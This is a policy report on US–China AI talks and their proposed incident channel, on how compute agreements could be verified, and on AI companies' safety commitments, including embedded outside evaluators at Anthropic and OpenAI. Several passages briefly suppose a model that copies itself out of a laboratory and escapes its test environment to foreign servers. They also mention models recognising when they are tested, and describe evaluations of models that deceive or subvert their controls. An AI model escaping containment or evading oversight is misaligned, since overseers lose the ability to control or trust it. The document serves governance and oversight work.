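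The Chinese government has also described the dialogue's place in the relationship in two ways. In May its foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the two governments. In September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), its commerce ministry called the New York talks the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism and named He and Bessent as the leads. If AI belongs to the trade talks, Beijing can more easily ask for tariff cuts or chips in return for promises on safety. Economic officials would also run the dialogue, making the shortage of technical experts that MacCarthy and Schonander warn about more likely.

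The agenda in both September texts is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. Bessent was much more specific in his November speech, referring to testing before release and to keeping human judgment in command. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua left out the dialogue, the incident channel and any mention of weapons.

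### One official's account of military AI

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither government seems to have published a text of the agreement, so its content depends on what Bessent said. He described it at one point as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another as covering only "major military actions".

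A drone that picks its own target in a small clash would break a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision, but probably not a rule that covers only major operations. Human "involvement" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or merely that one switched the system on.

Bessent may have been describing Xi's sentence about human control in stronger terms. Xi may also have agreed to more and preferred not to publicise it, or the Americans may have mistaken a general remark for a commitment. The Chinese omission is more significant because Beijing did report the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But that agreement was much narrower, and a government might well accept a broad principle in conversation before its military had worked out what the principle meant.

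Until a text appears, Bessent's account is good evidence that the presidents discussed the subject and weak evidence that China accepted a rule.

### What separate readouts do to the talks

A joint statement needs wording that both governments can defend at home, whereas separate readouts need only avoid contradicting each other too openly. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In May, Beijing had presented the talks as a way for the two leading AI powers to improve AI governance for the whole world. A joint text would have had to use the word "governance" or leave it out, and either choice would have disappointed one of the governments. Separate readouts let each side present the same dialogue as a success to its own audience, or "home table" in Putnam's terms,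 even though the two audiences would not have accepted the same description of it.

Even when nobody has leaked anything, trust between negotiators falls if the two descriptions differ on something that matters. If Bessent overstated what Xi said, Chinese officials have learned that a remark in a private meeting can be presented as a commitment on American television within a day, and they have reason to say less next time. If Xi did make the commitment, American officials must wonder whether China's silence means that it feels free to ignore the commitment.

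Disagreements like this can also stay hidden until the parties have to act. In 1971 the American and Soviet delegations did not learn that they read the words "together with" differently until they met again. In the US–China talks, the two sides have not published the wording. A short joint sentence on military AI would be hard to negotiate, but if the governments could not agree on one, they would at least know that they had no agreement.

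### What the incident channel would have to do

The channel is the most concrete result of the talks. Press coverage has compared it to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knows which incidents would trigger it or what notice each side would owe. Unlike a nuclear launch, which the other side's satellites can detect, a model that copies itself out of a laboratory may go undetected, so the other government may depend entirely on the warning.

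Suppose a Chinese company finds that a new model has broken out of its test environment and reached servers in other countries. A warning would have to pass through several steps:

1. The company notices and tells its government.
2. An official decides whether the incident is serious enough to report.
3. Someone sends a message with enough technical detail to be useful.
4. Someone in Washington receives it, understands it and can reach people with authority.
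5. Each government does whatever it has promised to do next.

Neither government has published anything about these steps. American descriptions of the threshold in the second step have already changed. On 20 September it was an incident that amounted to a national security event, but by November Bessent was speaking of serious incidents involving a country's own models. An escaped model that has done no damage might meet the November description but not the earlier one. Bessent also said that either side should "be able" to send warnings, which describes warnings as optional.

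Staffing may matter as much as the threshold. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined. A channel works only if both governments want to use it when they trust each other least, which is why Kelly and colleagues want the two countries to talk regularly before a crisis.

Duties after an alert are the hardest part to settle. The sender might have to provide updates until it has contained the model. The receiver might have to acknowledge the alert within hours and promise not to exploit the weakness it revealed. Without that promise, a cautious government would wait to report a problem until it had fixed it, when the warning would be much less useful.

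### Whether to publish the channel's rules

Companies will probably notice most incidents first, and they can't apply a reporting threshold they haven't seen. If the rules were public, outside experts could point out gaps, such as rules that cover released models but not those a company uses only internally. Other countries, whose servers an escaped model might reach just as easily, would learn whether anyone planned to notify them. A government that broke the rules could not claim afterwards that the incident had never qualified.

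But attackers can also use a published threshold to work out how much damage they can do without crossing it. A state that uses AI for hacking could keep each operation just small enough to avoid an official exchange. Publishing contact details would invite false alarms from impostors. A written duty to warn China about the failures of American companies would also be politically awkward, at least in Washington, because opponents of the talks could easily attack it. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

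The best argument for confidentiality is that a reputation for leaking in one capital could keep the other from sending alerts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an escaped model will reach American networks, and that retaliation for an unannounced arrival would do it 50 points of harm. The expected harm from staying silent is then 5 points. If a warning would prevent the retaliation, the only harm from sending it is embarrassment, say 3 points if the warning stays private and 8 if it becomes public. If the warning leaks with probability q, the expected harm from sending it is 3 + 5q, so Beijing will send it only if q is below 40 per cent.

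That argument does not apply to the rules. A government can publish the kinds of incident it will report, the office responsible and the time allowed for a reply, while keeping exact thresholds, contact details and individual messages confidential. The public first heard about the inspection method at Parchin from critics and a leaked draft, which suggests that announcing a procedure early is safer. The two governments could also publish the number of alerts each year, though in a year with only one or two, journalists could probably work out what they were about.

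Even well-designed rules would leave each government relying on the other's honesty, since the channel includes no verification of what companies are training.

### Unofficial dialogues

Unofficial talks, often called Track II dialogues, cover some of the subjects that officials have not settled in public. The participants are academics, former officials and sometimes company researchers, who cannot commit their governments. The talks commonly follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

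The longest-running US–China dialogue on AI and security is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. More than 30 people, including the former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, attended its thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Tsinghua's CISS. They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control". Governments that want to set a threshold for calling each other about an incident need much the same groundwork, because their officials will disagree about when to call if they use "loss of control" for different events.

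A former official in a Track II meeting can say that a proposed threshold is too high without anyone reading it as a concession. That is hard for a serving diplomat even in confidential talks, because the other side notes every position. Brookings (2026) argues that its dialogue has explored issues before governments had fully worked out their positions. Brookings has an interest in saying so as a co-organiser, and the claim is hard to check because the meetings are confidential. When an idea discussed in a Track II meeting later appears in an official text, outsiders usually can't tell whether the meeting was the source.

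In another unofficial dialogue, American and Chinese experts on the digital economy adopted a consensus document in October 2025, which the National Committee on US–China Relations has posted (NCUSCR 2026). The participants recognised that AI poses systemic risks that no single country can address, and they supported expert negotiations on tariffs and market access. The document makes their reasoning public but not their discussions. Such documents tend to be general, because every participant has to accept every sentence.

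People speak less freely in these meetings than the rule implies. Most Chinese participants work for state institutions and probably report back to officials, and many American participants brief US officials. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who say that official AI safety talks also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade a sceptical Congress that the dialogue is worth having, but because it is public, it also gives Chinese delegates a good reason to withhold their test results.

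## Proposed agreements on computing power: checking compliance without exposing secrets

An agreement to limit or monitor compute would need verification, which the US–China incident channel lacks, because each government would otherwise suspect the other of secretly breaking the agreement. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, but researchers have worked out in some detail how one might operate. Much of the difficulty is confidentiality, because an inspector who can see whether a data centre is breaking the rules can probably see much more than that.

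Inspection data, unlike a draft treaty, stays sensitive after the parties sign, and rival states and companies are more likely than journalists to exploit it.

### Why negotiators would start with chips

Chips are physical objects that can be counted, whereas an engineer can copy a data set in minutes or memorise an algorithm. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that the supply chain for AI chips is also narrow, which makes it easier to monitor. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

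Frontier models also need very large numbers of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so that the rules would leave smaller projects alone. At that scale, an agreement could cap the size of training runs and require developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping people build weapons of mass destruction, before releasing it widely.

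Compute is only a rough guide to risk. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute, and developers increasingly improve models after the main training run. A cap that looks strict when governments agree to it may be loose a few years later. Baker and colleagues note that proving a company stayed below a limit doesn't show that the limit was set at the right level.

The same chips run chatbots, medical research and weapons programmes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma in arms control, where states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Banning the chips would be easy to check but very expensive, so most proposals try to check how people use them.

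### Open enough, but not too open

Arms races waste both sides' money, yet governments rarely agree to stop them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors would learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as how to attack the site they inspect. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a country that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere at any time.

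In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- The transparency requirement sets a minimum. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating does not pay.
- The security requirement sets a maximum. Inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum level of inspection needed to detect enough cheating is no higher than the maximum the states will accept. If a state can already detect enough cheating with its own satellites and spies, as under SALT I, it needs no inspections, and the maximum doesn't matter.

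A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this might apply to AI. Country B agrees not to train models above a certain size, and country A inspects B's data centres. Let t be the chance that the inspections catch a secret training run. B gains 30 points if the run goes undetected and loses 20 if A catches it. B's average gain from cheating is therefore 30 × (1 − t) − 20 × t, so B will comply only if t is at least 60 per cent.

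A also learns about B's methods and security from inspections, and closer inspections reveal more. Suppose A could gain 30 × t points by breaking the agreement and exploiting this knowledge, where t is the level of inspection, and 24 points by keeping the agreement. A will then keep it as long as t is no more than 80 per cent. Any level of inspection between 60 and 80 per cent supports a deal.

Now suppose B runs military projects in the same buildings, so that the same inspections reveal twice as much. A could gain 60 × t by exploiting what it learns, and will keep the agreement only if t is 40 per cent or less. B will still cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent. No level of inspection meets both requirements, so the two countries keep racing although both would prefer a deal.

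If a device could check compliance while revealing only half as much, the maximum would go back up to 80 per cent. The parties could also make cheating less tempting. If a secret run would gain B only 10 points, any chance of detection from 33 to 40 per cent would work.

The history that Coe and Vaynman examine fits this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are built in plain view, but not aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. The British also resisted inspections because they had neglected their own stocks. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France how little a British guarantee was worth.

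In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. Later talks succeeded partly because American officials found a narrower method. Inspectors would watch a single factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This evidence comes from a few case studies, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. It shows fairly clearly that the trade-off between verification and secrecy mattered, but less clearly how often it was decisive.

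A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, so inspectors may need only modest access to count chips. But a chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. To tell the difference, inspectors have to get close to the developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are the company's most valuable secrets. Checking compliance with rules about what the chips do is therefore likely to require strict security.

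### A body that can keep a secret

Governments could have a third party carry out the inspections and report only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that, in principle, this would avoid the trade-off altogether if both sides trusted the third party to report cheating and keep everything else secret.

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, study when governments and companies give sensitive facts to such bodies. They describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which revealing a fact would help expose a violation but also let others adapt in ways that harm whoever revealed it. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to return to the sites and scatter the evidence. Companies have a similar problem, because cost data that might win a trade dispute could also help a competitor.

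Removing the sensitive details seldom solves this. In a 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson argue that when a government with a stake in the matter states a conclusion without supporting details, it looks like propaganda and is of little use to a court or inspector. An international body with secure storage and a reputation for neutrality can receive the details privately, check them, and publish only its verdict. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted such rules, and American officials then gave it intelligence that helped indict Slobodan Milošević. Almost half of the international organisations that Carnegie and Carson surveyed have some process to protect confidential information.

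The strongest evidence for this argument comes from nuclear inspections. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a 2019 article, Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after it became better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their theory directly predicts the increase in sharing, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret because the agency also gained new powers after inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden weapons programme in 1991. According to the agency's legal handbook, IAEA (2013), its governing board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors should look for undeclared material as well as check declared material, and in 1997 approved a model protocol that gave them wider access.

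For AI, this suggests that a government might share satellite images of a suspected hidden data centre with a trusted body even if it would not publish them. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes such sharing as critical to verifying arms control but risky, because the government may expose its sources and the body may appear to work for that government's intelligence services. Carnegie and Carson add that a government can choose which violations to report, so confidential sharing gives the states with the best intelligence some influence over who is scrutinised.

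### How nuclear inspectors protect what they see

The standard texts in IAEA (2026) date mainly from 1972 and 1997, and they limit exposure at several points:

- **Collection.** The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a facility's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's own premises and leave them there.
- **Access.** Routine inspectors go only to points in each facility that the state and the agency have agreed in advance, although this limit does not apply to special inspections.
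- **Managed access.** Under the 1997 protocol, a state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, for instance by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still do their job.
- **People.** A state can object to a particular inspector, and its officials can accompany inspectors. If it keeps refusing inspectors, the governing board can take up the matter.
- **Publication.** The agency can pass findings to its board and to staff who need them. It can publish summaries of the material it monitors only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree.

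A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation also requires a company that wants special handling for a sensitive document to identify the relevant part and give its reasons. The commission then weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the agency.

An AI agency could adopt most of these rules, but not the measurement that makes them work. Nuclear inspectors mainly account for material. They compare the uranium and plutonium that should be in a facility with what they measure, and report how much is missing and how accurate that figure is. They can do this without learning much about how the reactor works. An AI inspector who wanted to confirm that a developer had tested a model properly would have to examine the model, which the developer wants to keep secret.

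The nuclear system also has a gap that negotiators over AI might be tempted to copy. A state can withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, and the agency has no right to classified information about that use. If governments exempted their military data centres in the same way, they could hide the training runs that rivals fear most.

### What each proposal would reveal, and to whom

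The main proposals differ greatly in how much they expose. Except for the bottom row, the last column draws on work written in 2024 and 2025 by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues. Engineers may have made progress since then.

| Measure | What it reveals | Who sees it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with physical counts | How many chips a country has, and where | Inspectors and the bodies they report to | Access to data centres |
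| Location checks by the chips themselves | Each chip's rough location | The verifying body | Chips that resist tampering |
| On-site inspection and cameras | Buildings, equipment and movements of chips | Inspectors | Access to data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know and will tell | The verifying body | Protection for those who speak |
| Devices that check workloads | Whether the chips did what the company declared | Devices see the details, people see the verdict | Years of engineering and testing |
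| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms and experiments | Everyone | Secure data centres and a willing Washington and Beijing |

**Registries and location checks.** A registry would expose no code, but it would reveal to rivals how much compute a country has. A government that was further behind than others believed might object for the same reason as the Admiralty in the 1930s. Inspectors could check the entries by visiting sites and counting chips. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This reveals only the chip's general location, which helps confidentiality. But each chip signs its answers with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the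 key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

**On-site inspection.** Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and make sure nobody moved the chips. They would not need to read any code, but they would learn the layout of the building, which might help a saboteur.

Scher and Thiergart also describe limiting the connections between chips, so that groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text answers to users, but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and equipment, so the company could keep its models and data private. The limit is less useful if the rule restricts what a model can do rather than the size of its training run.

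**Devices that check workloads** try to prove a fact about a computation without revealing the computation itself. A company declares what its chips did, and the devices test the declaration. One method, "compute accounting", resembles the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the verifier confirms 6.5 million chip-hours of declared work. If a forbidden training run would take 5 million, the remaining 0.7 million is too little to hide one. But eight such data centres would together have 5.6 million unexplained chip-hours, which might be enough for a developer that could spread one training run across all of them.

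The verifier could confirm the declared hours by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the work in a small data centre that both governments trust and comparing the results. Sensors could measure electricity use to estimate total computing. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could be used to check for work that the company had left out. In each case the equipment would handle secret material but would be built to release only a result such as "matches" or "does not match".

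Security features inside the chips could do more. Some Nvidia chips already offer "confidential computing", which can restrict a chip to running code that both sides have approved and hide the data from both. A foreign government could use this to test a model without obtaining a copy, and a digital fingerprint of the model could show that the company later released the same one.

These methods would require governments to trust equipment instead of inspectors. A Chinese official would have to believe that an American chip contained no back door, and an American official would have to believe the same of any device that China helped build. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both sides vet the designs. They also warn that equipment able to switch chips off could concentrate power, so several parties should have to approve any use of it for enforcement.

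**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Large AI projects employ many people, some of whom may be willing to report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, confidential programmes in which staff report only to the verifying body. These programmes need no new technology, but they work less well where the state can punish an informant's family or choose staff for their loyalty.

Several weak checks may also be better than one intrusive check. In the earlier example, B needed to face a 60 per cent chance of detection. If accounting, interviews and foreign intelligence each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The figure would be lower if one trick could defeat all three, such as moving the whole project to a secret site with a few trusted staff.

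### The open alternative: AI 2040

Nearly all of these proposals assume that developers' secrets are worth protecting. The transparency plan that accompanies AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, mostly drops this assumption. It sets out four regimes, and its designers favour the most open one, "total research transparency". Their guesses of how much progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects are in the third column:

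| Regime | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public, apart from model weights, much of the training data and a few other items | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | American and Chinese auditors inside the data centres, who publish reports both sides have approved | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send information out | About 14% |
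| Halt to large-scale AI research | Nobody, since there is no such research | Not applicable |

The designers say they are not security experts, so the figures are best read as a ranking. Even filtered transparency would leak a great deal, because researchers remember what they have learned when they go home.

Under the favoured regime, the public could examine the code and experiments behind new models and buy time on the same machines. Outside experts could then challenge a company's argument that its model was safe. Without them, regulators might depend on the company's own staff. Developers would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors would see any improvement at once. The designers acknowledge that this openness would help secret projects, but they fear badly informed regulation more.

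A limit of about one megabyte per second on data leaving each research site would help keep model weights secret. At that rate, a thief could still extract a hypothetical two-terabyte model in about 23 days. But the public would receive a copy of everything that went out, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary traffic. If the disguised data made up 1 per cent of the total, the theft would take more than six years.

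Publication changes the bargaining problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. A rival gains nothing by breaking an agreement in order to exploit algorithms that everybody already has. But the leading country gives up its advantage immediately, and its companies lose what sets them apart from competitors. The plan's designers expect leading companies and much of the US government to oppose it. They also expect that some developers, no longer able to hide their results, will avoid safety research that might make them look bad.

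A halt would expose the least, since inspectors would only need to confirm that no large-scale research was happening anywhere. But hidden chips would also matter most under a halt. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons change the balance of power more when the other side has none. Similarly, inspectors enforcing a halt to AI research would need little information from each data centre, but governments would have to be very confident that they had found them all.

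### If the verifying body leaked

If an inspector leaked a company's training methods to a competitor, the company would lose money and its government might lose a military advantage. The inspected country could not undo the damage by leaving the agreement.

A leak about the inspections could help someone cheat. If a country learned which pieces of work the verifier would rerun, or how many unexplained chip-hours would trigger an alarm, it could plan a violation to avoid detection. Stolen chip keys would be worse, because they could be used to forge reports that look genuine.

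Even a leaked suspicion could do harm. A newspaper might report an unexplained gap in a country's accounts before the verifier had found that it was a measurement error. The verifier might then be unable to explain itself, as the IAEA was when the arrangement for sampling at Parchin leaked. An agreement could therefore let the verifier confirm or deny a few listed facts, such as whether it had completed an inspection.

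The greatest damage from a leak would probably come from how governments responded. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 points to the inspected country if its inspection data stays secret, and −40 if its rival obtains and exploits the data. If the country thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of that, the agreement is worth 7.5 points on average, and the country stays in. If a leak raises its estimate to 25 per cent, the agreement is worth −2.5 points, and the country shuts the inspectors out. It would do this at any estimate above 20 per cent, even if the rival had received no data.

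Iraq in the 1990s shows the danger of inspections that expose other secrets. The UN sent inspectors to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction. American intelligence penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam's personal safety, so inspectors could not examine it without learning how to reach him. Coe and Vaynman, who draw on recordings of Iraqi meetings, argue that this is why Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

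Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear of espionage was not its only reason for secrecy. The case also involved deliberate spying by a powerful member state rather than a leak to a reporter by an employee. Still, an AI agency would face similar pressure, because its inspectors would enter buildings that intelligence services would want to see. If a government refused access, its rival could not tell whether the government was protecting trade secrets or hiding a training run.

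Ordinary leaks may be less of a threat. Officials whom Carnegie and Carson interviewed said that sensitive information rarely leaks from the organisations studied, partly because governments share it only with a short list of vetted staff. But these officials have an interest in saying so, and successful spying leaves few traces. One admitted that members expected a few states to break into some of the organisation's computers, but used the system anyway because it kept the information from everyone else. That reasoning works poorly for AI if the one state able to break in is also the rival.

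The agency would protect secrets best by holding very little data. Inspectors could examine records on the company's premises, and devices could delete the raw data once both sides had accepted the result. But nobody could go back later to check a disputed finding.

### What governments could use now

Scher and Thiergart thought governments could verify many agreements fairly soon if they allowed enough access. Inspectors could start counting chips, installing cameras and interviewing staff. Limits on the connections between chips would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment. Most other methods would take years to develop, although the two researchers thought engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the hardware-based checks until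 there was much more research and testing.

Most of the verification methods that reveal the least are unfinished, and those ready now rely mostly on human inspection. Governments that wanted an agreement in the next year or two would therefore have to accept more exposure of secrets or less certainty about compliance than governments that could wait. They could also choose rules that suit the available methods. A register of large data centres and a cap on very large training runs would be much easier to check than a promise that every new model had passed a particular safety test.

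The United States and China could also start testing the monitoring equipment before they agree on any limits. Each could put one commercial data centre that does no military work into a joint trial, and let the other side's engineers try to cheat the sensors or extract secrets from them. The trial would give negotiators measurements of how much cheating a device detects and how much secret information it reveals, both of which they would have to guess at present.

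## AI companies' safety commitments: what outsiders may see and publish

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI companies, so outsiders see only what the companies agree to show them. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary promises to the White House that covered outside testing and public reporting on their models. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed another set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later.

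### The Seoul promises and their exception

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, but they could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share the details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company judges for itself what is disproportionate and whom to trust. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company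 that involved no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the published frameworks. As of its December 2025 update, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. This count doesn't show whether companies follow their frameworks, and a company that sets a vague threshold can always deny having crossed it.

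Fewer companies have let outsiders check. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR stated that, apart from the gaps it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

California has since turned part of the Seoul commitments into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they cut, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The Seoul commitments don't require this, so a reader of a voluntary framework may not know that anything is missing.

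### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. And models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, a testing organisation, was preparing to place its own staff inside companies, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the first two points hold regardless.

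In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also notes.

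Giving up the veto was a real concession. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any part of the text. Their review came out five days later but began under older terms. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR researchers changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report and had seen none of the underlying data.

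Anthropic had already announced in September that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators in the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither kind of funding yet exists for this purpose. Anthropic also acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company currently writes its own standards.

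### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman of OpenAI answered Amodei's promise on 12 September with a similar one, to give outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed in advance. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

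The assignments are short and specific. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

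| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Company's control over the text | Can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information |
| Company's control over publication | No veto | Can request a delay |
| What evaluators may disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

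NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but considers the assessors credible and the projects valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker than Altman's promise, and the pilot plausibly meets it.

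Giving outside assessors a narrow scope limits what can leak. An assessor who studies only deception tests learns little about how OpenAI trains its models, so OpenAI has less reason to redact the results. But a narrow scope also lets the company steer assessors away from a problem without redacting anything.

There is good reason to delay a report that describes a weakness attackers could exploit before the company fixes it. But delays matter more in AI than in most fields because the models change quickly. A report that comes out four months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

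### What the redactions removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first large product of its access to Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

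METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but on its own it supports any figure from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. They have to trust METR on much of the rest, including most of the case for the 80 per cent.

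So METR lost nothing under the old terms, when Anthropic could veto publication, but lost most of its best evidence under the new ones. The most likely explanation is that evaluators who see more also see more that a company wants to withhold. The subject matters too, because competitors care more about how fast a company's research is moving than about whether its models misbehave. The right to publish is therefore of limited value, since a company gives up fairly little by granting it if it can still redact any non-public information, as Anthropic could in this assessment.

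Midway through METR's work, before METR could reach a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Nothing had to be redacted, and the public knows about the change only because METR was allowed to disclose it. The right to describe the limits of an evaluation, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", may therefore be more valuable than it looks.

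An evaluator might hesitate to use that right. METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, apart from free use of its models, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare the two, and a quarrel with either would put that at risk.

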